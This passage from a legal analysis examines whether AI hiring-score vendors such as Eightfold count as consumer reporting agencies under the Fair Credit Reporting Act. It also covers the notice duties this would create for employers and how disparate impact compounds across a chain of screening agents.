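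According to the plaintiffs, employers typically look only at highly ranked candidates and often discard the rest before anyone opens their applications. The plaintiffs don't state what scores they received, because applicants can't see Eightfold's evaluation. Bhaumik's quick rejection is consistent with their account, but a simple filter that Microsoft set up itself could also explain it. The plaintiffs don't need to prove that employers discard low-ranked applications unread to win on coverage, because the score only has to be one factor in the decision.

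### Eightfold's defence

Eightfold argued in April that the Act doesn't govern software that analyses information consumers provide for employers' internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In July it added that it compiles no dossiers from third-party sources and sells no reports, and its brief said the Act "does not cover every party or software that touches consumer information", according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). It has also told the press that it does "not scrape social media and the like" and that its platform works on data that candidates share or customers provide, according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*.

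Part of this is a dispute about facts, which Eightfold can't win on a motion to dismiss. The denials also leave gaps, because a company can license or buy profiles without scraping them, and data from a customer may include information the applicant never supplied.

The legal part is stronger. If an employer runs its own applicants through a program, the employer has evaluated them and nobody has sent it a report. On this view, Eightfold is like the spreadsheet maker in *Mobley*. The plaintiffs answer that Eightfold evaluates people itself and sells employers the result.

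### What the Fannie Mae cases decided

Gonzalez Rogers must follow the Ninth Circuit's *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), which also concerned a company that licensed evaluation software. The association, better known as Fannie Mae, buys home loans from lenders. Lenders can use its program Desktop Underwriter to find out in advance whether Fannie Mae would buy a loan. They enter the borrower's details and import credit reports, and the program returns its findings.

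Richard and Kristin Zabriskie had once sold a home in a short sale, meaning their lender agreed to let them sell it for less than they owed. Fannie Mae's rules made them ineligible for two years, compared with seven for a foreclosure. When they later tried to refinance, three of the eight findings wrongly showed a foreclosure, and two lenders turned them down. The trial judge ruled that Fannie Mae was a consumer reporting agency, and a jury awarded the couple $30,000. The Ninth Circuit reversed, two to one.

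The majority assumed, without deciding, that Fannie Mae assembled or evaluated information on consumers. It ruled for Fannie Mae on the statute's purpose requirement, which it read as requiring intent. Under that reading, a company is a consumer reporting agency only if it intends to supply consumer reports to third parties. It isn't enough that lenders will inevitably use its findings to judge borrowers. Fannie Mae intended to tell lenders which loans it would buy.

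The Fannie Mae ruling helps Eightfold less than it might seem. Fannie Mae was announcing its own future decision, whereas Eightfold's scores are useful only for other companies' hiring decisions. The majority also relied on the Second Circuit's decision in *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* from the same year, but Thomson Reuters had forbidden subscribers to use its database for background checks on job applicants and had taken steps to stop them. Eightfold markets its scores to recruiters, so it can't easily deny that it intends employers to use them for hiring.

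Eightfold can still say that it intends to supply software, not reports, but that argument again raises the question of whether it assembles or evaluates anything. The court's first opinion, in January 2019, decided that question in Fannie Mae's favour, according to Justia's summary of *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019). The amended opinion of October dropped that ground, so Eightfold has no binding decision that licensing software falls short of "assembling or evaluating".

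Judge Robert Lasnik did answer the question in his dissent. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce the Act, had advised that a company that sells software for processing credit reports is not a consumer reporting agency. Lasnik replied that the staff had assumed a seller with no further connection to the information. Fannie Mae ran the program on its own network, obtained the credit data under its agreement with lenders, and had an interest in the result. He compared Fannie Mae to a company that owns a laser measuring device, points the laser itself, and sells access to the measurements.

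Courts don't have to follow a dissent, but the comparison fits AI agents better than it fit Fannie Mae. Under Google's protocol, the remote agent does the work on the vendor's side and the employer never holds the software, so a vendor that works this way will have trouble arguing that it only sold a tool.

Lasnik also considered what the findings contained. He wrote that a bare recommendation on whether Fannie Mae would buy the loan would probably not have supported a claim, but Fannie Mae also reported a foreclosure. A scoring agent that returns only "2.5" is closer to the bare recommendation, while one that adds "no evidence of a nursing licence" reports a fact about the applicant, which may be wrong. Vendors usually advertise giving reasons for a score as transparency, but on Lasnik's view those reasons would make the Act more likely to apply.

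Two years before *Zabriskie*, in *McCalmont v. FNMA*, the same court let another couple's claim against Fannie Mae go ahead on what Lasnik called identical facts. *Ninth Circuit Reverses Dismissal of Plaintiffs' FCRA Complaint Against Fannie Mae* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2017) describes the ruling, which the court did not publish as precedent. Judge Carlos Bea dissented because he thought the findings described the loan's eligibility and communicated nothing about the couple.

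Eightfold could adapt Bea's point, since it describes its score as a match between a profile and a position and "not a stand-alone score for a candidate". But a recruiter who knows the position's requirements will take a low match to mean that the candidate falls short of them. The engineer's list of features also includes predictions about the candidate's career, which are about the person under any interpretation.

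In the two Fannie Mae cases, the claim that survived a motion to dismiss in 2017, when the court had only the complaint, failed in 2019 after a trial. Likewise, if Gonzalez Rogers lets *Kistler* go ahead, she will have found the theory plausible, but Eightfold could still win on the evidence.

TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs are stretching decades-old law to cover a matter that should be left to legislators. The plaintiffs reply that Congress was worried about computers from the start. They quote a speaker in a 1970 debate who warned of people being reduced to "blips" in "a stolid and unthinking machine". Neither argument is likely to decide the case. The *Zabriskie* majority accepted that courts should read the Act generously but still refused to let its general aims override its wording.

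### The guidance the government withdrew

In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that administers the Act, published a circular on "algorithmic scores" for hiring. In two passages that Outten & Golden quote, the Bureau said that a company could be assembling or evaluating consumer information if it collects consumer data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers, or if it generates scores with data from anyone other than the employer receiving them, including its other customers and public sources. According to the plaintiffs, Eightfold does both.

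The Bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025. The withdrawal did not change the statute, as Epstein Becker Green point out, and applicants can still sue under it. The circular would not have bound Gonzalez Rogers in any case, but its reasoning may still persuade her. The Federal Trade Commission's old guidance persuaded the *Zabriskie* majority, which found that the guidance followed the Act's wording. However, the Bureau no longer supports the circular's reasoning, and vendors have less reason to fear that the Bureau will bring such cases itself.

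The withdrawal could also affect what the plaintiffs recover. The damages of $100 to $1,000, and any punitive damages, are available only if the violation was willful. The plaintiffs cite the circular to argue that Eightfold knew or should have known that its conduct conflicted with published guidance. But every application for which they give a date came after May 2025. For those applications, they will have to argue willfulness mainly from the statute's text, which is harder when judges disagree about what it means.

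### Where the data comes from

Suppose an agent scores an application from an employer, returns the score to that employer and keeps nothing. The circular's second passage would not have covered this agent. The Act's wording might, since a company can qualify by "evaluating" alone and the definition doesn't require outside data. But a court that read the wording this literally would have to treat the makers of ordinary résumé software as consumer reporting agencies. Eightfold's defence fits this kind of agent best and would probably succeed.

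An agent's score is much more likely to count as a consumer report if the agent adds outside data, because it then assembles information as well as evaluating it. The agent can also attach a stranger's public profile to an applicant with the same name, and the applicant can't correct the mistake without knowing about the profile. This is close to the harm Congress had in mind in 1970, when one company had files on 45 million people that covered their drinking and their marriages.

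A vendor can pool data across employers in two ways. It may keep what a person told one employer and use it to score the same person for another. That is a traditional dossier, and the plaintiffs infer from Eightfold's privacy policy that the company can do this. Or a vendor may use thousands of people's applications to train a model that then scores someone else. Eightfold advertises "aggregated, anonymized" data of this kind. The Act fits this second practice less well, because a consumer report must contain information bearing on the person it describes, and the training data is about other people. Credit scores also rely on patterns in other borrowers' histories, but they use the borrower's own file too. Now that the Bureau has withdrawn its circular, a claim based on training data alone looks weak.

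### Vendors A, B and C

In the invented case, Vendor A filters applicants using only what they submitted, so it has the best chance of staying outside the Act. Whether the software or the hiring manager chose the criteria matters much less here than it did in *Mobley*, because the Act's definitions concern information about the candidate.

A consumer report has to be a communication, but A passes on only the people who meet the criteria and sends nothing about the others. The employer could work out who failed by comparing A's list with the full set of applicants, but to find a report on those people, a court would have to treat the omission of their names as a communication. If A instead returned every name marked "meets" or "does not meet", this problem would not arise.

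Of the three vendors, B is the most likely to be a consumer reporting agency. It charges for scores, draws on outside data, and supplies the results to companies that will use them to choose whom to interview. The definition of a consumer report covers any "written, oral, or other communication", so it doesn't matter that B's score goes to another company's software before any person sees it. It also doesn't matter that B worked for this employer only once, because the word "regularly" applies to B's business as a whole.

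B's remaining defence is purpose. If B runs a general people-search agent, forbids its use for hiring and enforces the ban, but the employer's coordinating agent picks it anyway, B resembles Thomson Reuters. The ban alone may not be enough, because the Federal Trade Commission warned in 2013 that a company can't escape the Act just by declaring that it isn't a consumer reporting agency. B loses this defence if its Agent Card lists candidate scoring.

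B might also argue that it is the employer's legal agent, so the employer isn't a "third party". In 2004 a federal court in Pennsylvania accepted a similar argument for Freddie Mac, another buyer of home loans, reasoning that Freddie Mac shared credit information with the lender as its principal. In 2009 a court in Connecticut rejected the idea behind that ruling as contrary to the purpose of the Act. Lasnik used the argument against Fannie Mae, reasoning that its agreement to act as the lenders' agent helped show that it did the assembling itself. The argument is also risky for a hiring vendor, since under *Mobley* a legal agent can be directly liable for discrimination.

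### Does repackaging a score make a reseller?

Vendor C, which turns B's scores into a shortlist, may seem to be a reseller under the Act, but the Act defines that term narrowly. A reseller is a consumer reporting agency that assembles and merges information from the databases of one or more other such agencies in order to supply it to a third party. It keeps no database of the merged information from which it could produce new reports.

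C can be a reseller of B's reports only if B is a consumer reporting agency. Even then, it isn't clear that a score B computes on request is information "contained in the database" of B. C must also merge information, which an agent that forwards one vendor's scores unchanged doesn't do. Such an agent may not assemble or evaluate information either, in which case it isn't a consumer reporting agency at all. An agent that combines B's scores with a background-check company's records fits the definition of a reseller much better.

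Besides forwarding scores, C decides the order of the candidates and where the list ends, which is itself an evaluation. The definition of a reseller applies only "to the extent of such activities", so C could be a reseller for the scores it passes on and an ordinary consumer reporting agency for the ranking it adds. If C also stores the scores to improve its next shortlist, it risks losing reseller status completely.

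If B and C belong to the same corporate group, B may be able to share outside data with C without creating a consumer report, provided the group clearly tells applicants about the sharing and lets them refuse first. That exception covers only sharing within the group, not what C then sends to the employer.

The same test applies to the company that runs the coordinating agent. An employer that runs its own coordinating agent is only a user of the reports. But some employers will rent the agent from another company, which combines the results from A, B and C and presents them to the recruiter for a fee. That company is assembling information on consumers for someone else's hiring decision, even if it never scores anyone.

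## Who must notify a rejected applicant under the Fair Credit Reporting Act?

Suppose a court decides that Vendor B's match scores are consumer reports. The employer then owes applicants most of the notices, while B, as the consumer reporting agency, has to keep its reports accurate and correct mistakes. The duties fall in this order:

| When | Duty | Section | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agency sends a report | Certify to the agency that the employer follows the Act | § 1681b(b)(1) | Employer |
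| Before the employer obtains a report | Tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission | § 1681b(b)(2) | Employer |
| While preparing the report | Follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy | § 1681e(b) | Agency |
| Before a rejection | Give the applicant a copy of the report and a summary of rights | § 1681b(b)(3) | Whoever intends to take the adverse action |
| After a rejection | Send a notice that names the agency | § 1681m(a) | Whoever took the adverse action |
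| If the applicant asks within 60 days of that notice | Provide a free copy of the applicant's file | §§ 1681g, 1681j | Agency |
| Within 30 days of a dispute, in most cases | Reinvestigate and correct errors | § 1681i | Agency |

An employer can follow this sequence fairly easily for a background check on one finalist, but doing so is much harder when software scores every applicant.

### Permission before the score

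Under section 1681b of the U.S. Code, *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, B may send a score only after the employer has certified that it told the applicant and got permission, and that it will follow the rules on rejection. The employer must also certify that it won't use the report in violation of equal-opportunity law, which is hard to promise if nobody has checked how B scores different groups. B must take reasonable steps to verify who is asking and why. If a coordinating agent finds B through an Agent Card and orders scores within seconds, both companies need to have built these checks into the exchange.

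The employer's disclosure must stand alone, so a line in a careers website's terms and conditions isn't enough. Wells Fargo's disclosure form also included a sentence releasing the bank from liability. In 2015 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia allowed an applicant's claim over that sentence to proceed in *Manuel et al v. Wells Fargo Bank, National Association*.

The federal disclosure only has to tell applicants that the employer may obtain a consumer report. It doesn't have to name the agency, so an employer can get permission with the application, before its coordinating agent has picked a scoring vendor. The 1975 California statute in *Kistler* requires the disclosure to name the agency.

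Congress relaxed these rules for truck drivers and some other transport workers who have dealt with an employer only by mail, telephone or computer. These applicants can consent to a report orally or electronically, and the employer can reject them first and notify them within three business days. The ordinary rules still protect other people who apply online, so an employer would struggle to argue that receiving many online applications excuses it from sending applicants copies of their reports before rejecting them.

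### When does the rejection happen?

The applicant must receive the copy before any adverse action based even partly on the report. The Act defines adverse action, in section 1681a(k) of the U.S. Code, to include a denial of employment and "any other decision for employment purposes that adversely affects" an employee or applicant. In a chain, the adverse action could be B's low score, the cut-off that Vendor C applies, or the rejection email.

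In *Goode v. LexisNexis Risk & Information Analytics Group, Inc* (DuBois, 2012), a federal judge in Pennsylvania considered a screening company that classified applicants itself. LexisNexis ran a database in which member employers recorded thefts by their staff. When a member asked about an applicant, LexisNexis looked for a match, graded the applicant on criteria it had agreed with that member, and labelled anyone below a threshold "noncompetitive". It then sent the applicant a copy of the report on the employer's letterhead, and a rejection letter several days later.

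Keesha Goode applied to a Family Dollar store in May 2009 and got the first letter because a former employer had reported her for theft. The letter told her to dispute the report with LexisNexis, and she did. According to her complaint, she heard nothing from Family Dollar itself after her interview.

LexisNexis argued that only the employer could take an adverse action. DuBois disagreed because, on the facts alleged, no employer reviewed the label after LexisNexis assigned it. The label itself was therefore a decision that hurt the applicant, and LexisNexis had made it before sending her anything. The Act requires any "person" who intends to take adverse action to send the copy, and a consumer reporting agency can be such a person. DuBois distinguished the 2004 Freddie Mac ruling because an independent lender in that case weighed Freddie Mac's "caution" label before deciding.

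He also distinguished *Obabueki v. IBM* (2001). IBM's personnel staff had decided to withdraw a job offer over a past conviction, sent the applicant his report two days later, and formally withdrew the offer five days after that. The court held that the internal decision was not yet an adverse action. DuBois reasoned that the applicant could still have changed IBM's decision, whereas Goode had no real opportunity to change the outcome.

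DuBois was ruling on a motion to dismiss, and he himself called the question close. Other judges have reached different results on similar facts:

- In *Manuel*, Wells Fargo staff coded an applicant "ineligible". A screening company's system then sent him his report, and would have rejected him automatically if he hadn't responded within five business days. The court left it for trial whether the code was an adverse action. It stressed that the code was the only thing Wells Fargo told the screening company about the applicant, according to the National Law Review.
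- In 2016 Judge Gibney, in *Costa v. Family Dollar Stores of Virginia, Inc*, took the employer's side. The screening company Truescreen's *Court Rules Automatic Scoring of Background Check Does Not Constitute Adverse Action* reports that he treated a "not recommended" code as only the "formation of intent" to reject. Williams Mullen, a law firm, quotes the reasoning for this view, which is that an employer can't announce an intention it hasn't yet formed.
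- The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Branch v. Government Employees Insurance Company* (2017) refused to rule for the insurer GEICO before trial. GEICO graded applicants "Fail" before they had seen their reports, then gave them seven business days to respond. Of 426 people it failed over their criminal records, 96 later passed.
- Rite Aid won against an applicant who complained that it hadn't waited the full five days. She had already telephoned the company about her report, and the court found that she had had a sufficient chance to dispute it, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *District Court Rejects Technical Adverse Action Claim* (2018).

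Courts mostly ask whether the applicant could still change the result, but *Branch* shows that a case may continue even when the waiting period demonstrably works.

The complaint in *Kistler et al v. Eightfold AI Inc* lists "a lower ranking score" as an adverse action. But the score is also the report, and nobody can give an applicant a copy of a score before it exists. This problem didn't arise in Goode's case, because the theft record existed before LexisNexis labelled her. DuBois also endorsed a broader idea from *Adams* (2009), in which a staffing agency took adverse action merely by forwarding a bad report. If a court applied that idea to B, B would have to show each applicant the score before showing it to the employer.

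If nobody reviews the applicants below Vendor C's line, the cut-off is the more convincing moment, because the decision has taken effect for all of them. Under *Goode*, C could be liable for failing to send copies first. The employer would be responsible too, because it set up a process that made C's line final. Daniel Cohen, a lawyer who represents consumers, argues in Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* (2026) that instant screening causes the harm the Act exists to prevent, a rejection based on information the person never saw.

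An employer can delay the adverse action by treating everyone below the cutoff as provisionally rejected, sending them the required copies, and giving someone the power to move people back above the cutoff. Gibney's reasoning would then protect the employer, and DuBois's probably would too.

Under the Act, an employer can reject an applicant without sending a rejection email. The phrase "any other decision" covers decisions made without a letter, and the rejection has plainly taken effect once the employer has filled the job. Counting a rejection only from the email would suit employers best, since they could then claim to have taken no action against the many applicants who never get one.

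### A notice that gives no reasons

Screening companies sent the letters for Family Dollar, GEICO and Wells Fargo, and a company that runs AI agents could do the same for an employer. Federal Trade Commission staff advised in 1998 that an employer stays liable if it hires someone else to handle its notices. DuBois accepted this but added that the advice doesn't protect the contractor.

The notice after a rejection must give the agency's name, address and telephone number, and tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy of the report and to dispute errors in it. It must also state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. The Act doesn't require the employer to give reasons either.

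That statement can be true of B if the employer chose the cut-off, because B then supplied a number without knowing what would happen to a person who scored 2.5. It is much less credible for C, which decided where the list ended. LexisNexis's letters to Goode similarly said that it "did not participate in any employment decision", but DuBois found that, on Goode's account, LexisNexis had made the decisive one. Congress required the statement without providing for an agency whose output removes people automatically.

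The notice's statement about reasons is also misleading for an AI score. B can't explain why the employer wanted a 3, but it may be the only company that can find out why this applicant got a 2.5. The notice is useful to the applicant mainly because it names B as the company to ask or sue.

### Getting a score corrected

Before a rejection, the applicant gets a copy of whatever B sent the employer, even if that was only "2.5" and one sentence. According to Midpage's *Moore v. Rite Aid Hdqtrs*, the court in an earlier ruling in the Rite Aid case dismissed a claim that the applicant should also have received the signed statement behind a theft report, because the screening company had never given it to Rite Aid.

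The applicant has to ask the agency for the underlying material. DuBois held that a signed statement of this kind belongs in the file that LexisNexis must disclose. He pointed to the statement of the other plaintiff, Victoria Goodman, which had two sets of handwriting and a passage denying that she had meant to steal anything. LexisNexis had told her that its report was accurate, and without the statement she could not show why it might be wrong.

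B's outside data plays the same role as that statement. But section 1681g exempts "risk scores or predictors" from the file, and B could argue that a match score is a predictor. The applicant might then get the score only from the employer and the data only from B. A file also contains only what the agency has recorded and kept, so it may be empty if B deletes everything after returning the score.

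B has 30 days to reinvestigate a dispute, or up to 45 if the applicant sends more information during that time. B must delete or correct anything it finds to be wrong or can't verify. The Act doesn't require the employer to wait for the outcome, so an employer that pauses for five business days can reject the applicant on the sixth, and a correction on day 30 helps only with later applications. Goode applied in May 2009, and LexisNexis's answer to her dispute was dated 6 August.

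B must also follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", even if no one has complained. The privacy group EPIC's *Amicus Briefs* page describes a ruling on LexisNexis's failure to require middle names when it matched people to records. LexisNexis argued that names differ too often for it to investigate every discrepancy, but the court rejected that excuse. An agent that attaches a public profile to an applicant because the names match is also relying on too little identifying information.

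These duties work best for facts, such as whether a GitHub account belongs to the applicant or to somebody else. An applicant would find it far harder to show that a predicted "likelihood of success" is inaccurate, and a court might well treat the prediction as an opinion that B is entitled to hold.

If B's outside data includes public records that are likely to hurt the applicant's chances, section 1681k of the U.S. Code, *Public record information for employment purposes*, also applies. It requires B either to notify the applicant when it reports the records or to keep strict procedures to ensure that they are complete and up to date. Selling through another vendor doesn't remove this duty. LexPlug's *Henderson v. Corelogic National Background Data, LLC* summarizes a 2016 ruling that a company selling criminal records in bulk to other agencies was itself an agency.

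### Who can sue, and for how much

Federal courts hear claims only from people who have suffered a concrete injury. In *Manuel*, the court accepted that withholding information the Act guarantees was such an injury. A year later, the Supreme Court held in *Spokeo v. Robins* that a breach of the Act's procedures doesn't always cause a concrete injury.

Applicants who never got a copy of their background report can often sue. The screening company Asurint's *Court Determines Plaintiff Can Sue for Alleged Pre-Adverse Action Failures* describes a court that let a woman sue after her employer only told her that it was withdrawing its offer because of her report. Asurint's *Court Allows FCRA Authorization & Adverse Action Claims to Proceed* covers another case, in which the court held that the notice process does more than let people dispute errors. On that view, an applicant with an accurate report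 may still have lost something, such as the chance to explain it.

The Ninth Circuit was stricter in *Dutta v. State Farm* (2018), ruling against an applicant because no explanation he could have given would have changed the hiring decision. A person with a low match score and no factual error to dispute would have trouble under that ruling, especially without knowing the cut-off.

Most courts let applicants sue over a missing copy of the report but read section 1681m as leaving enforcement of the final notice to regulators. An applicant who received the copy but no final notice therefore usually has no claim.

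An applicant can recover damages of $100 to $1,000 without proving a loss, but only if the violation was willful, which includes reckless. For a negligent violation, an applicant can recover only actual losses and legal costs. DuBois ruled that the timing of the copy could not be a willful violation because the law was unclear and no appeals court had decided the point. He let the claim over the withheld statements go ahead as a willful violation because LexisNexis had no reasonable basis for its reading of the law. A vendor that misjudges when a cut-off becomes an adverse action may therefore pay little, but one that refuses to disclose a file takes a bigger risk.

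### What happens to the other 917

If 1,000 people apply to the invented employer and Vendor C shortlists 83, up to 917 people may have a right to a copy of B's report before the employer rejects them.

Applicants whom Vendor A filtered out don't have this right if A's filter is not itself a consumer report, because B never scored them. If A removed 300 people, for example, 617 rejected applicants would still have the right. Someone who ranked 84th with a score of 4.5 has it too, because they were rejected partly because of the report. Some of the 83 may gain the right later, if the recruiter turns them down partly because of B's score.

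The software would have to pause for each applicant's written permission before B scores anyone. It would have to pause again after C sets the cutoff, while the employer sends out the copies and waits. The Act sets no specific waiting period, but employers commonly wait five business days, partly because of a consent order that LexisNexis accepted in an earlier case.

The employer could interview the 83 applicants during the wait, but if it also filled the job then, waiting would be pointless for everyone else. An agent that books interviews by itself, as Workday's can, would need instructions to keep some interview slots open.

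The employer would also need someone to read the replies. GEICO required an employee to check throughout the waiting period whether applicants had corrected their records, and it had 426 failing grades over roughly two years. The hypothetical employer could have more than that from a single advertisement. If a correction leads B to raise one applicant's score enough to put her on the shortlist, someone else drops to 84th place, and the employer has to send that person a copy and wait again.

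## How is discrimination measured when each agent handles one stage?

An applicant can use a copy of her consumer report to check what a vendor recorded about her, but not to learn whether the software rejects women more often than men. That requires counting how many women and men entered a stage and how many of each passed it. Such counts are the usual evidence of disparate impact. In a delegation chain, the measured disparity depends on the stages at which the count starts and ends.

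### What each side has to prove

The disparate-impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither had much to do with job performance, and both kept out far more Black workers than white workers. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Title VII also covers the effects of employment practices. According to the Justice Department Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a memo hostile to the doctrine, Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect.

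In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Court made these claims harder to win. Workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery had pointed out that most of the cannery jobs went to nonwhite people and most of the better jobs to white people. The Court held that the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused the difference and bore the burden of disproving the employer's justification for it. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress kept the first requirement but made employers prove their justification.

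A disparate impact claim under Title VII now has three steps. The applicant must first prove that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer must then prove that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by proving that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

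Under disparate impact doctrine, "practice" covers more than tests. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights noted in 1990 that the Supreme Court had extended the doctrine in 1988 to subjective decisions, such as hiring based on an interview. The recruiter's choices from the final shortlist therefore count as a practice too.

In the invented case, the employer could find the second step hard. One way to show that Vendor B's score relates to the job is to show that people with higher scores later perform better. An employer whose coordinating agent found B last week has no record of how people B scored went on to perform, and B may have tested its scores on different jobs.

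The third step may be easier for the applicant in a chain than with one tool. If the coordinating agent compared several Agent Cards before picking B, the employer had alternatives available, and an expert could run the same applications through one of them. The applicant would still have to show that the alternative works as well. She would also have to show that the employer refused it, which is difficult if nobody on the staff knew it existed.

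### Two formulas and a rule of thumb

The first step usually begins with two calculations:

selection rate = people in a group who pass the stage ÷ people in that group whom the stage considered

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group that does best

Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", their term for disparate impact.

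Suppose the invented employer's 1,000 applicants were 500 men and 500 women, and 83 of them reached the shortlist.

| Stage | Men who passed | Women who passed | Selection rates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A filters | 400 of 500 | 340 of 500 | 80% and 68% | 0.85 |
| Vendor B scores | 200 of 400 | 150 of 340 | 50% and 44% | 0.88 |
| Vendor C shortlists | 50 of 200 | 33 of 150 | 25% and 22% | 0.88 |
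| Whole chain | 50 of 500 | 33 of 500 | 10% and 6.6% | 0.66 |

The selection-rate ratios of the stages multiply, so a chain can fall below 0.8 even when every stage is above it. If three stages have ratios of 0.85, 0.88 and 0.88, each vendor can truthfully tell the employer that its ratio is above 0.8, but the chain's ratio is 0.66. To keep the whole chain at 0.8, each stage would need a ratio of about 0.93 in a three-stage chain and about 0.96 in a five-stage chain.

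If women had reached the shortlist at the men's rate, it would have included 50 women, 17 more than it did. No vendor can close this gap alone. If A passed men and women at the same rate and the later rates didn't change, the chain's ratio would rise only to 0.78. Equal rates at B alone or at C alone would bring it to 0.75.

### Where the four-fifths rule misleads

The four-fifths rule compares selection rates and ignores how many people are behind them. If an agent considers ten men and ten women for a specialist post and passes five men and three women, the ratio is 0.6. Passing one more woman would have raised it to 0.8. Under the Guidelines, an enforcement agency can discount a large difference that rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, and it can act on a smaller one that is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

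Courts often ask whether a gap exceeds two or three standard deviations. Chance alone produces a gap of two or more in roughly one case in twenty. In the table, A's gap is 4.3 standard deviations, B's is 1.6 and C's is 0.7. The whole chain's gap is 1.9, just below the usual threshold, because only 83 of the 1,000 applicants succeeded.

The two tests therefore give different results. A looks acceptable under the four-fifths rule and the chain does not, but the statistical evidence of a disparity is strongest for A and borderline for the chain. A lawyer for the rejected women would want both figures, and might well sue over A first.

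The impact ratio also makes early filters look fairer because it compares pass rates, not rejection rates. An agent that passes 98% of men and 90% of women has an impact ratio of 0.92, yet it rejects women five times as often as men. Vendor A rejects 32% of the women and 20% of the men, so a woman is 1.6 times as likely to be rejected at that stage.

When an agent searches for candidates, nobody has applied, so the denominator of the selection rate is unclear. It could be everyone in the database, everyone who met the stated requirements, or everyone the search returned. If the vendor counts only the people its search returned, any group the search overlooked is missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

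### Fair parts and an unfair whole

Every vendor in the table treats women somewhat worse than men. A chain can also be unfair when each stage, tested alone, looks perfectly equal. Bower, Kitchen and colleagues studied this in *Fair Pipelines* (2017), using the example of deciding whom to interview and then whom to hire. They measured fairness by equal opportunity, which requires that qualified people in each group have nearly the same chance of selection. They proved that a pipeline can fail this standard even if every stage meets it, but they also identified conditions under which the guarantee carries over to the whole pipeline.

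Agents that each pass men and women at equal rates can still produce unequal results in a chain, often because the vendor tested the later agent on all applicants rather than only those the earlier agent passed. Suppose vendors A and B each test their software on the same 500 men and 500 women, and each passes 250 of each. The ratio of women's to men's pass rates is 1.0 for both. If the employer then runs one after the other and the same 250 men satisfy both agents, all 250 get through. If the agents favour different women, perhaps only 125 satisfy both, and the chain's ratio is 0.5. This could happen if A looks for unbroken employment and B for a senior job title, and the two go together more often in men's careers than in women's.

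A bias test that B ran for another customer can't show how B treats the women A let through. Multiplying the stage ratios gives the true overall ratio only if the vendors measured each one on the people who actually reached that stage.

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) uses a different standard, individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose at hand have similar chances. Suppose two similar applicants have a 90% and an 80% chance of passing a stage, and a ten-point gap is acceptable. After three such independent stages, their chances of passing all three are 73% and 51%, a gap of more than twenty points. The paper proves more generally that a system built from fair components can be unfair, and that group-based measures can give misleading signals when components combine.

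Both papers are theoretical, so they show what can happen but not how often. Dwork and Ilvento also proved that components that look unfair can combine into a fair whole. An employer might hope to remedy an unfair stage by making a later one compensate for it, but Connecticut lost in court after trying something similar.

### A balanced result that did not excuse a biased test

In 1978 Connecticut gave a written exam to welfare staff who wanted permanent posts as supervisors, and excluded anyone who failed from further consideration. Winnie Teal and three other Black employees, who had already done the job provisionally for almost two years, failed the exam and sued.

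Counsel told the Supreme Court at oral argument that 26 of 48 Black candidates and 206 of 259 white candidates had passed. The pass rates were 54.2% and 79.5%, for an impact ratio of 0.68. The state had set the pass mark at 65, apparently to lessen the effect on Black candidates.

About a month before trial, the state chose whom to promote from those who had passed. It considered past performance, supervisors' recommendations and seniority, and applied what the appeals court called an affirmative-action programme. It promoted 11 Black candidates, 42% of those who had passed, and 35 white candidates, 17% of those who had passed. This more than made up for the first stage. Over the whole process, the state promoted 22.9% of Black candidates and 13.5% of white ones.

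In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this "bottom line" was no defence. Title VII forbids practices that tend to deprive "any individual" of opportunities, and a person excluded by an unjustified test is not helped when someone else of the same race is promoted. The state could still have defended the examination by proving that it measured skills a supervisor needs.

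Justice Powell's dissent has considerable logical force. Teal had used group figures to show that the test was discriminatory, so Powell thought the state must be free to answer with group figures for the whole process. The majority replied that the statistics only help find the unjustified barrier, and that a person it excluded was still excluded, whatever the figures for the whole process.

*Teal* means that an employer can't excuse Vendor A's filter by instructing Vendor C to favour women. The 1991 Act also forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer can instead change a criterion or cut-off for everyone before the next round of hiring, or replace the vendor.

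### Which agent does the applicant have to name?

The table presents the opposite problem from *Teal*. No stage falls below 0.8, but the total does. A rejected woman would like to rely on the total, but Section 2000e-2(k)(1)(B) of Title 42 of the U.S. Code normally requires her to show that each particular practice she challenges causes a disparate impact. If she proves that the elements of the decision-making process "are not capable of separation for analysis", a court may treat the process as one practice.

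Congress designated a memorandum as the official legislative history of this provision. Under that memorandum, a court may analyse functionally integrated practices as one practice, such as height and weight requirements that an employer uses together to measure strength.

B's score and C's cut-off fit that description fairly well, because the score excludes nobody until a cut-off is applied, and the cut-off has no meaning without the score. Together, B and C selected 50 of 400 men and 33 of 340 women, an impact ratio of 0.78. Each stage was above the four-fifths threshold on its own, but they fall below it when a court treats them as one. Vendor A's filter is harder to combine with them because it applies its own criteria and produces its own list.

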